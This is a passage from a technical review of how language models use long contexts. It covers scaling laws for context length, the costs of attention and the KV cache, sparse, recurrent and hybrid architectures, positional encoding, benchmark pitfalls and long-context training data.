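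Here γ is the loss that would remain however much text the model saw, and β sets how fast the loss approaches γ as the context grows. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplies the first term by 2^(−β), or about 0.7. Each doubling therefore removes about 30% of the loss above γ, not 30% of the total loss. Four doublings, from 1,024 tokens to 16,384, remove about three-quarters of the loss above γ.

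Larger models had larger values of β, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that these models use context more effectively. That is right in proportional terms, but a larger β doesn't guarantee a larger gain in nats, because a larger model may have less room to improve. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| | β | Removable loss at 1,024 tokens | Removable loss at 16,384 tokens | Share removed | Gain in nats |
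|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model** | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 67% | 0.134 |
| **Larger model** | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 75% | 0.090 |

The larger model comes closer to its own loss floor, but the smaller one gains more from the extra text. A small model might need the text to learn a fact that a large one already knows. The loss results therefore support the view that larger models use context more fully, but not that they always gain more from it. Meta's comparison is also uneven because the two smaller models were trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens and the two larger ones on sequences of 16,384. The smallest model has 7 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show whether there is a size below which models gain nothing.

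### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A longer window can also hold more worked examples of a task. GPT-3's window had room for 10 to 100, and Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples often grew with model size. But nost's objection applies here too, because larger models may just be better at inferring the task.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, gave models up to 511 examples. They used 12 versions of Llama 2, made from the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each with six context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks were arithmetic, common-sense questions, and translation into English from five languages. To predict the score P, between 0 and 1, they multiplied a term for training compute C by a term for prompt length n:

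$$P = \left[1 - e^{-A\,(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right] \times \left[1 - e^{-B\,(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right] \times \sigma(w - n)$$

Each bracket rises towards 1 with diminishing returns. The last factor is close to 1 while the prompt fits in the window w and close to 0 once it doesn't. (The paper prints n − w, which under the usual definition of σ would penalise the prompts that fit.) The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each task.

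The formula was tested on longer prompts by refitting it without any prompts over 10,000 tokens, then using it to predict the scores on the excluded prompts.

| Task | Average error, all prompts used in the fit | Average error on held-out prompts over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| Translation | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The errors are small, but the prediction was fairly easy. The first few examples helped a lot and later ones added little, especially in common-sense questions and translation, so if a curve had flattened by 10,000 tokens, the prediction was accurate as long as the curve stayed flat. Models benefited more from additional examples in arithmetic.

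Because the formula multiplies a compute term by a context term, it assumes that larger models gain more percentage points from added text. Suppose that the compute term is 0.4 for a small model and 0.6 for a large one, and that a longer prompt raises the context term from 0.5 to 0.9. The small model gains 16 percentage points and the large one 24, although both improve by the same proportion. Montgomery and colleagues chose a product because they expected context to help only as far as a model can use it. That is plausible, but their 12 models differ in training compute by only a factor of two, which is too little to test it well. The formula also worked for most of five other models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, with many errors near or below 0.05, but it missed by 0.26 on common-sense questions for Gemma-2-2B. Larger models seem to gain more from the first few examples, but it remains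 unclear whether they also gain more from the hundredth.

Long prompts made up of many examples of one task are also undemanding, because a model can overlook half the examples and still do well. Montgomery and colleagues ran the same models on RULER's artificial retrieval tasks, where overlooking a detail can lead to a wrong answer. With the 128,000-token window, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 78% on 4,000-token inputs to 38% on 64,000-token inputs, and the larger model's fell from 82% to 45%. The larger model kept slightly more of its accuracy, but both models' accuracy dropped steeply on inputs well within their windows. The formula can't represent this decline, because its prompt term never falls.

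### How much a model has to remember

Some limits on the use of text may follow from the text itself. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, start from the information that the two halves of a passage share, meaning how much knowing the first half X reduces uncertainty about the second half Y. They estimated it for books and Wikipedia articles with Llama 3.1 405B and found that it grows as a power of the passage's length L:

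$$I(X;Y) \sim L^{\beta}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

The two halves of a text must be compared as wholes, because the relation between individual tokens doesn't show how much information the halves share. If a text repeats one random word, each token determines every other at any distance, but the halves share only the identity of that word. A network could predict such a text with almost no memory. Ordinary prose requires more memory because it keeps adding names, events and claims that matter later.

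When a model reaches the middle of a passage, everything it can use from the first half must be in its stored state z, apart from the current token. The information that it can carry across therefore has an upper limit:

$$I_{\text{model}}(X;Y) \le k \cdot \dim(z) + \log V$$

Here dim(z) is the number of values in the stored state, k is a constant, and V is the number of different tokens. If the shared information grows as L^β, the state must grow at least as fast, which Chen and colleagues call the L²M condition. An early estimate of β, for very short texts, was about 0.5, which would mean a text 100 times longer needs a state 10 times as large. A later estimate was 0.95, which would mean a state about 80 times as large, although Chen and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high.

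A transformer of any size meets the condition because it stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows in proportion to the text. A network with a fixed memory must be made larger to meet it as the text gets longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2 models with Mamba, a design that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. On 4,096-token passages from books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did equally well at first, but GPT-2 did better on later tokens. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model did worse than a 790-million-parameter Mamba model early in the passage but matched it further in.

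The claim that small models can't reason over long texts thus has a theoretical basis for networks with a fixed memory, but not for transformers. Even for fixed-memory networks, the condition only concerns how memory must grow with text length, so it can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will run out of memory. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, since a transformer can store every token of a novel and still fail to attend to the relevant one.

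### When a longer context makes a model worse

According to Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, the amount of training data sets a best context length. They split a model's loss into two parts:

$$\text{Loss}(l, D) = R(l) + \frac{A(l)}{D^{\alpha(l)}}$$

The first part, R(l), is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees l tokens. It can only fall as l grows, but by less and less. The second part is the extra loss of a real model that has learned from D tokens of training data. Longer contexts differ from one another in more ways, so the same amount of data covers them more thinly. The exponent α therefore shrinks as l grows, so adding data helps less. Beyond some length, the second part rises faster than the first part falls. The table illustrates this with invented losses.

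| Context length | Perfect predictor | Extra loss, little data | Total, little data | Extra loss, more data | Total, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.08 | 3.08 |
| 4,000 | 2.90 | 0.25 | **3.15** | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| 16,000 | 2.85 | 0.34 | 3.19 | 0.13 | **2.98** |
| 64,000 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 0.19 | 3.02 |

With little data the best context length is 4,000 tokens, and with more data it is 16,000. Shi and colleagues trained a cut-down GPT-2 on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text and also found that each amount of data had a best context length, which grew with the data. But they trained each model until it began to overfit, and Chinchilla was trained on about 1,900 times as much data as their largest set. The effect may matter little at the context lengths that such large models use, unless training texts of that length are scarce.

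*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* describes a similar optimum with more data. Its models had 20 million to 750 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens from long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests was lowest with a window of about 8,192 tokens, while scores on language-understanding and knowledge questions were highest at about 2,048. Models of all four sizes got worse beyond these points, so making the model larger did not prevent the decline within this range.

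Because the tests supplied no long context, that result doesn't measure how well the models used long passages. It shows that training on long passages can harm a model's work on short ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model stores fewer facts in its parameters when it can look them up in its context during training. When they kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the early improvement and the later decline disappeared.

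They found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models that had trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. This held across model sizes, so how heavily a model relies on the text it is given depends on its training as well as its size.

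## Architectures for long texts and how they behave at scale

A longer context takes more computation to process, whether or not the model uses it well. To reduce that computation, developers have created designs that skip or compress most of the distant text, and nearly all the leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) now use one. The long-context prediction therefore depends partly on whether these designs gain the same abilities with scale as ordinary attention does.

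### What a long input costs

Kaplan and colleagues estimate how many operations a transformer needs to process one token:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d$$

The first term is the compute for the N parameters, each of which takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second is the compute for attention over a context of n_ctx tokens, in a network with n_layer layers of width d. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives the following amounts of compute per token.

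| Context, in tokens | Parameter term | Attention term | Attention relative to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 350 billion | 5 billion | 1.4% |
| 32,768 | 350 billion | 77 billion | 22% |
| 1,048,576 | 350 billion | 2,470 billion | 7 times |

In a standard transformer, N is about 12 × n_layer × d², so the two terms are equal when the context length is 12 times the width d. For GPT-3 that happens at about 147,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left the attention term out of their estimates of training compute because their contexts were short relative to the width of their models, which made the term small.

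At a given context length, attention takes up a smaller share of the compute in larger models. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), if models keep the same proportions as they grow, the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term varies as n_ctx / N^(1/3), so a model with eight times the parameters can have twice the context at the same ratio. However, most leading open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those count towards the parameter term, so attention again makes up a large share of the total.

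A model repeats this work for every token it reads, so attention's total computation grows with the square of the text's length. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), most developers pretrain on short sequences and extend the context later because training on long ones takes a lot of compute.

Long texts also require more memory. To write each new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which it stores in the KV cache. For each token, GPT-3 stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each in every layer, or 2.4 million numbers in total. At two bytes per number, that is 4.7 megabytes. A full window of 2,048 tokens takes up just under 10 gigabytes, and a million tokens would take up 4.7 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip can hold.

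Developers have shrunk this store in several ways. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads and 8 sets needs a quarter of the memory. Multi-head latent attention stores a shorter list of numbers from which the network can compute the keys and values. Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. By combining such methods with sharing between layers, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduced the part of the store that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. This is 1/437 of the amount that DeepSeek's first model needed.

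### Reading only part of the text

The simplest way to save computation is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, such as 128 or 4,096. Once the text is longer than the window, computation per token and memory use stop growing. But as in the Local Transformer, information from further back can reach a token only indirectly, layer by layer.

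Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but reads only a small part of it for each token. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one version:

1. A small component called an indexer divides the earlier text into short blocks and averages the keys in each block.
2. It compares the current token's query with these averages and gives each block a score.
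3. The attention heads then read only the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks, plus the last few tokens that don't yet fill a block.

The indexer still compares every token with every block, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, though much more slowly than the work of full attention. With a million tokens of context, Qwen's attention step runs 7.6 times faster than full attention when processing input and 4.9 times faster when generating output.

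*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines sparse attention with compression. According to Lockwood, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, some layers merge the stored entries of every four tokens into one and then pick 1,024 merged entries for each query. In a million-token text, those entries cover 0.4% of the tokens. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of the roughly 7,800 merged entries. At that length, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much memory as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2.

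A layer with sparse attention can't use a passage that the indexer fails to pick, so the indexer needs good training. Qwen's developers added the indexer late in training. They trained it for 1,000 steps to imitate full attention, then trained the whole network with it. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

The evidence that models lose little by reading only selected positions comes mainly from retrieval tests. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model, built by the Korean company SK Telecom, that reads 2,048 positions per query. The paper reports no loss of long-context quality and a score of 94.6 on RULER at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. But in most RULER tasks, the sentence to be found closely resembles the question, which is the easiest case for an indexer. A harder case would be a clue in a novel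 that looks nothing like the later passage it explains.

### Compressing the past into a fixed memory

Recurrent layers, including the kind called state-space layers, don't store separate keys and values for past tokens. They keep a table of numbers, the state, which stays the same size however long the text is. Each new token updates it. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that Qwen uses, each head has a state S and updates it as follows:

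$$\tilde{S} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - \tilde{S}^{\top} k_t, \qquad S_t = \tilde{S} + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The layer first multiplies the old state by a factor α between 0 and 1. It then looks up the value the state holds for the new key k and subtracts it from the new value v. It writes the difference e into the state with a strength β, also between 0 and 1. Finally, it reads from the state using the query q.

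Suppose a novel places Alice in Paris and later in Rome, and both sentences produce the same key, for Alice's location. If the layer only added each new value, the state would hold a mixture of Paris and Rome. Under the rule above, with α and β close to 1, the layer looks up Paris and adds the difference between Rome and Paris, so the state then holds Rome. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement from the Chinese company Moonshot, lets different rows of the state fade at different rates. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that this lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

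A fixed-size state has limited capacity, though. If keys are 128 numbers long, a head can store at most 128 unrelated facts without error. Beyond that, the facts interfere with one another. This limit explains Mamba's weaker results late in a passage in Chen and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2.

Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which mix full-attention layers with a larger number of layers that need less computation, often in a ratio of one to three. According to *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), the layers complement each other because full attention retrieves exact details from anywhere in the text, sliding windows preserve nearby detail, and recurrent layers supply a compact memory. Some developers combine recurrent layers with sliding windows without any full attention, which keeps memory use constant as the text grows. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context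 Linear Attention* (2026) notes that recurrent layers of this kind become faster than full attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

### Telling the network where each token is

Attention compares tokens by content, so a transformer needs another way to represent how far apart they are. Most use rotary position encoding. It treats each query and key as a list of pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. In a head whose queries and keys have d numbers, pair i turns by

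$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d} \text{ radians per token}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

where b is a constant called the base. A query at position m and a key at position n then match to a degree that depends on their content and on the distance m − n, but not on where in the text the two tokens are. The first pair completes a circle about every six tokens and so registers short distances. The last pairs turn very slowly and register long ones.

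The slow pairs cause trouble when a developer widens the context window, because they turn to angles that did not occur in training. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* used heads with 64 numbers and a base of 100,000. The slowest pair turned by only 13 degrees over the 16,384 tokens of a training sequence, but would turn by 27 degrees over a text of 32,768 tokens. The researchers raised the base to 500,000 before training on the longer texts, so that the slowest pair turned by less than 6 degrees over 32,768 tokens. Xiong and colleagues had used the same method at Meta. Another method, YaRN, slows the slow pairs but leaves the fastest ones unchanged, so the network can still tell neighbouring tokens apart.

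Developers can also leave out positional encoding. The network still gets some information about order because each token can attend only to earlier ones, and recurrent layers add more because they process tokens in sequence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no positional encoding in any layer. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that nothing therefore needs rescaling when the window grows. Qwen's developers tried removing positional encoding from their full-attention layers and saw little difference during pretraining. After later training, however, the model without it was much more likely to generate text endlessly, so they kept the rotary method.

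### A benchmark that misled researchers

For several years, researchers used Long Range Arena, a benchmark from 2020, to help choose between such designs. Its six tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying film reviews character by character, and deciding whether a path connects two points in an image presented as a sequence of pixels. The inputs are 1,000 to 16,000 items long. Researchers trained small networks on each task from random starting parameters, and transformers did badly. Many papers cited those scores as a reason to develop new architectures.

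In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) repeated the tests, but before training a network to give the right answers, they pretrained it to predict missing or upcoming items in the same training inputs, so it saw no extra data. The table compares the average accuracy (%) of transformers and S4, a state-space model that had done very well on the benchmark.

| | No pretraining | Pretrained on the task's own inputs |
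|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original small size | 53.7 | 81.8 |
| Transformer, larger, with rotary encoding | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Pretraining cut S4's lead over the larger transformer from 12 points to half a point. The transformer then did better on the three tasks with text or lists, and S4 did better on the three with images. Pretraining also helped when Amos and colleagues kept total computation the same.

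A likely reason is that a single label for a sequence of thousands of items gives a model little information about which items matter, whereas predicting the items themselves gives it thousands of training signals. S4 starts with parameters chosen to preserve distant information, so it has less to learn. The benchmark had mostly measured how much of the solution each design had built in. This supports the strong scaling hypothesis in one respect, because a general architecture learned from data what S4's designers had put in by hand. But S4 kept a practical advantage on the longest inputs. On images of 65,536 pixels, it reached 87% after pretraining, while the transformer needed too much computation to run.

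### Do different designs end up equally good?

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, from June 2026, tested whether the choice between hybrids still matters after long training. It compared a standard transformer with six hybrids, each of which alternated full-attention layers with either sliding-window layers (of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens) or one of three kinds of recurrent layer. The researchers trained each design at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting token embeddings), on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. Half of the training documents were long.

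All seven designs had almost the same average loss throughout training. LongPPL, which measures how well a model predicts tokens that depend on distant text, differed greatly between designs early in training, and the hybrid with 2,048-token windows did worst. With more training, all the designs reached a similar LongPPL.

The smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid learned to use distant text much later in training than it learned to predict text in general. As training increased from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, loss fell by only a tenth, from 4.37 to 3.94, but LongPPL fell from 91 to 11. Adding a component that mixes neighbouring tokens improved LongPPL from 91 to 81 in the shortest training run but made it slightly worse in the longest, 11.4 instead of 11.0, so comparing the designs only after short training would have led to the wrong conclusion.

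The designs probably converge because they have the same full-attention layers. When the researchers limited those layers to about 2,000 tokens in trained models, LongPPL rose sharply. Limiting the other layers made little difference, even though the recurrent ones could in principle carry information from any distance. However, the researchers had given the recurrent layers quite small states to keep the models equal in size, and larger states might carry more information.

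The researchers attribute the poor start of the hybrid with 2,048-token windows to a related effect they call "Large-Window Laziness". A window of that size already contains most of the text that helps predict the next token, so the full-attention layers gain little from learning to look further back. Retrieval heads formed later in this hybrid than in the others. With 128-token windows, the model relied on the full-attention layers for anything further away, and they learned to retrieve it sooner.

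The researchers then improved the full-attention layers directly by removing their positional encoding. They trained three designs on about 100 billion tokens each and tested them on RULER with 16,000-token inputs. They used two model sizes, the largest of the earlier four (0.22 billion parameters, including token embeddings) and a new one (0.66 billion).

| Design | 0.22 billion parameters | 0.66 billion parameters |
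|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 25.1 | 47.2 |
| Half the layers with 128-token windows | 35.3 | 46.1 |
| The same, without positional encoding in the full-attention layers | 44.8 | 52.9 |

With full attention, tripling the parameters raised the score by 22 points on about the same amount of text. But the small model with both design changes came within 3 points of a standard transformer three times its size. On short tasks, the three designs scored within a point of one another at each size, so the usual tests would not have shown the advantage.

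These models are still very small, and the researchers trained none of the other hybrids at the larger size, so they extrapolated the convergence of all seven designs there from smaller models. The Qwen team's own comparison used far larger models, with 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. On nine tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, a model with full attention throughout averaged 49.9, a hybrid with sliding windows 51.2, and a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 53.8. At this size too, replacing three-quarters of the full-attention layers did not lower the average score, but none of the nine tests measures performance on long texts.

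### When ordinary choices cost half the score

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, reached a much less reassuring result with larger models. They trained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a collection they call OlmPool, on the same 140 billion tokens. They then extended each one with 10 billion tokens of training on 64,000-token sequences. The models differed only in choices that developers of the Llama, Qwen or Olmo models had already made:

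- whether to rescale queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which makes training more stable, and where in each layer to apply a similar rescaling
- whether to use grouped-query attention
- whether to give three out of four layers a sliding window of 4,096 tokens
- whether to pretrain on sequences of 4,096 tokens or 8,192

On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks that includes retrieval and question answering, scores on 32,000-token inputs ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst design scored 47% lower than the best. Most of the design choices did little harm individually. Sliding windows lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models that had it. The number of harmful choices a model included, out of four, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

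Nothing the researchers measured before the extension predicted these differences well. Training loss accounted for 29% of the variation, and a shorter version of HELMET for 32%. OlmPool shows that models with the same loss can differ greatly in their ability to use long texts. This is evidence against the view that design details don't matter much, which was encouraged by Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss hardly depends on a network's shape.

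Rescaling queries and keys lowered performance more than any other single choice. Adding it to the design of Llama 3, along with the change in where layers apply rescaling, lowered performance by 3.8 points, and removing both from the design of Olmo 3 raised it by 6. One explanation is that rescaling queries and keys makes attention less sharply focused. If all other tokens match equally well, a head that puts half of its weight on one token must give that token a score higher than the rest by the natural logarithm of their number. This difference is 8.3 for a text of 4,096 tokens and 11.1 for one of 65,536, and rescaling makes such large differences harder to produce.

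### Would more training close the gaps?

Bertsch and colleagues tested in two ways whether the designs converge with more training. First, they varied the extension training of three designs from 1 billion to 50 billion tokens. All three improved, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still performed worse than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion. They also continued pretraining two designs to 2 trillion tokens and extended checkpoints saved along the way. The gap between these two stayed fairly constant from 140 billion pretraining tokens onwards.

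This seems to contradict the June study, where gaps closed. The amount of training can explain only part of the disagreement. Most OlmPool models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, well short of the point where the June study's gaps began to close. But the longest run used nearly 300 tokens per parameter, and the difference remained.

The difference in what the researchers varied is probably more important. The June study varied what the same full-attention layers were paired with, which mainly affected the speed of learning. Two of the OlmPool choices, grouped-query attention and the rescaling of queries and keys, change the full-attention layers themselves. If those layers do most of the long-range processing, as the June study found, weakening them should do lasting harm. Removing their positional encoding, which also changes the full-attention layers, made a clear difference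 even after 100 billion tokens.

Sliding windows are harder to classify. OlmPool's windows covered half of the 8,192-token training sequences, so they may have delayed learning in the way the June study describes, and that part of the loss could disappear with enough training. Bertsch and colleagues didn't test this separately. More training will probably make up for layers that use less compute when they are placed alongside good full attention, but probably not for impaired full attention.

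When a large model fails on long texts, defenders of the full-scale claim can point to OlmPool as a case where the architecture was at fault.

### What the leading open-weight models use

The makers of the strongest models publish little about their architectures, but open-weight models are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The table lists some prominent open-weight models in rough order of release.

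| Model | Year | How its layers reach distant text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Full attention in every layer |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | Full attention mixed with sliding windows |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | Full attention mixed with recurrent layers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Sparse attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Sparse attention over groups of 4 tokens, mixed with full attention over groups of 128 |
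| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 24 layers of full attention and 69 recurrent layers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | One layer of sparse attention for every three recurrent layers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Compressed sparse attention in 38 of 40 layers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 24 layers of sparse attention and 69 recurrent layers |

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the last Kimi model keeps the recurrent layers of Kimi K3 and replaces each full-attention layer with one that reads up to 2,048 positions per query. The full text stays available, so the next query can pick different positions. DeepSeek has gone furthest in reducing computation. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, its V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation to write each token.

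In effect, the indexer is a search component and the recurrent state is a separate memory. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, models might need these two additions to handle long texts. But developers adopted them mainly to save computation, and SK Telecom's best reported result for sparse attention on long texts is that it does no worse than full attention. These designs are therefore not evidence that attention alone would have failed. Designs that need less computation let developers get more from the same computing budget. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture, data and training methods together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, but it does not separate their effects.

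Attention has proved hard to replace. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka's count of 101 published models, lists 27 that mix sliding windows with full attention and 22 with recurrent layers. Only one, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, has no attention.

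## Whether long-text ability needs long-text training

Whatever their architecture, most models train on short sequences for nearly all of pretraining and on long ones only in a later stage, called long-context continued pretraining. If models learn little in that stage, that is evidence against the claim that a large model trained only on short texts can't reason over long ones.

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose the main rival to that claim. They hypothesize that a model learns to use information anywhere in its input mostly during ordinary large-scale pretraining, and that further training only has to extend that ability to longer inputs. They took Llama 2 models, which Meta had pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and continued training them on longer ones. After 500 million to 5 billion more tokens, at most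 0.25% of the 2 trillion Meta had used for pretraining, the models could retrieve a sentence from anywhere in a 128,000-token input.

This evidence comes largely from the needle-in-a-haystack test, which a model can pass by copying. Copying is the skill models are most likely to learn from short text. In the small models that Tokui and colleagues studied, the heads that copy from distant text had begun to form before any training on long sequences. The test therefore can't show that models also learn from short text to combine or reason about distant facts.

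Even on this view, some training on long texts is necessary. Fu and colleagues themselves found that methods which extend the window with minimal training fail the needle test, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. The dispute is about how much long-text training a model needs, and for what.

### Forty billion tokens

Gao and colleagues at Princeton first trained Llama 3 8B, which has a context window of 8,000 tokens, on up to 5 billion tokens of the data mixture that Fu and colleagues recommended. They tested it on a range of tasks from HELMET. Its scores were still rising at 5 billion tokens on two of them: answering questions from a set of retrieved documents and ranking documents by relevance. The rise was clear only after they fine-tuned each saved copy of the model on a small set of instructions and responses.

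They trained their final model, ProLong, on 20 billion tokens in 64,000-token sequences and another 20 billion in 512,000-token sequences. The table compares it with other models on HELMET and on NoCha, a set of paired true and false claims about recent novels. A model passes a NoCha pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | HELMET average, 128,000-token inputs | NoCha, books under 75,000 tokens (%) |
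|---|---|---|
| ProLong, 8 billion parameters | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 49.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 55.6 |

Llama 3.1 had 800 billion tokens of long-context training. ProLong used 5% as much and still did better than the Llama model of the same size. Good long-context training also made up for a lack of parameters on HELMET's broad average, where ProLong nearly matched a Llama model with almost nine times as many. It did not do so on NoCha, which requires reasoning about a whole book and is the task closest to what the long-context prediction is about. The larger Llama model was well ahead there, and ProLong barely beat chance.

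In trials of 5 billion tokens each, a mixture of 60% long documents and 40% short ones gave the best results. Using more long text lowered long-text scores after fine-tuning. Code repositories were best for looking up exact values in a long list, books were better for learning from many examples, and an equal mix of the two gave the highest average. Changing only the source of the short documents moved the long-text average between 52.0 and 54.6, compared with 50.9 to 54.6 for changing the source of the long ones, so some of the ability these tests measure evidently comes from short text.

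Fine-tuning results suggest the same. The instruction set that worked best for ProLong had conversations averaging 1,200 tokens, yet the model could follow instructions about inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced even 1% of that set with artificial long examples, the average score fell from 55.7 to 54.1. The ability to follow instructions thus carried over from short inputs to long ones, in a model that had already learned to read long inputs.

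### Training on longer texts than the test requires

Gao and colleagues also trained two models from the midpoint of ProLong's training, each on 4 billion more tokens, one in sequences of 64,000 tokens and the other in sequences of 512,000. They then tested both models on inputs of 64,000 tokens.

| Task | Before | After training at 64,000 | After training at 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up values | 96.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 |
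| Questions on retrieved documents | 52.7 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| Ranking documents | 22.8 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| Learning from many examples | 70.6 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The longer sequences helped on all four tasks, though by half a point or less on two of them. They also use more compute per token, which gives them an advantage in the comparison.

To explain the gain, Gao and colleagues suppose that a model learns to connect two pieces of text a certain distance apart only from examples at exactly that distance. If a connection spans 64,000 tokens, eight documents of that length offer eight positions for it, one in each, while a single document of 512,000 tokens offers 448,001. In general, a document of length nd offers (n − 1)(d − 1) more positions for a span of d tokens than n documents of length d. They admit that real models generalise between distances, so this is only an intuition. Taken literally,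 their supposition would make the short-training claim true by assumption, since a model could never learn a distance it had not seen.

### The supply of long texts

Long documents are scarce. Gao and colleagues counted the text in documents of at least 64,000 tokens in SlimPajama, a public training collection.

| Source | Tokens in documents of 64,000 or more |
|---|---|
| Books | 33.2 billion |
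| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 15.3 billion |
| Scientific papers | 5.2 billion |
| Single code files | 2.8 billion |
| Wikipedia | 0.1 billion |

That is about 57 billion tokens. They obtained another 98.8 billion from a separate collection of code by joining all the files in each repository into one document. They did not order the files by dependency, so related files could end up far apart, giving the model more practice at connecting distant parts of a text.

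Larger private collections contain more long text. Liang and colleagues at Tencent used 200 billion tokens, three-quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. More than a third of that long text came from web pages, and most of the rest came from books and scientific papers.

Much "long-text training" also consists of short documents packed into long sequences. In the 2026 study *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, documents under 16,000 tokens made up 53% of the text in the 32,000-token stage, and documents of at least 512,000 tokens made up under 3%. A developer training a model on million-token sequences therefore has to repeat a small stock of very long documents, join shorter ones, or make long documents artificially. This matters for the full-scale claim because a model with a million-token window may have been trained on few texts in which the beginning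 helps to predict the end.

### A law for long-text training

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* provides the most systematic measurements. The researchers, mainly at Tsinghua University, trained models of five sizes. For each of the four smaller sizes, which had up to 245 million parameters (not counting token embeddings), they combined five amounts of training on 4,096-token sequences (90 to 450 tokens per parameter) with five amounts on 32,768-token sequences (10 to 50 tokens per parameter). They tested nine more combinations at 821 million parameters, for a total of 109.

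They measured LongPPL, the error on tokens that depend on distant text, using 10,000 government reports. Its logarithm, ℓ, is the average loss on those tokens, and they described it with a constant and three power laws:

$$\ell = C + A\,N^{-a} + B\,S^{-b} + G\,T^{-g}$$

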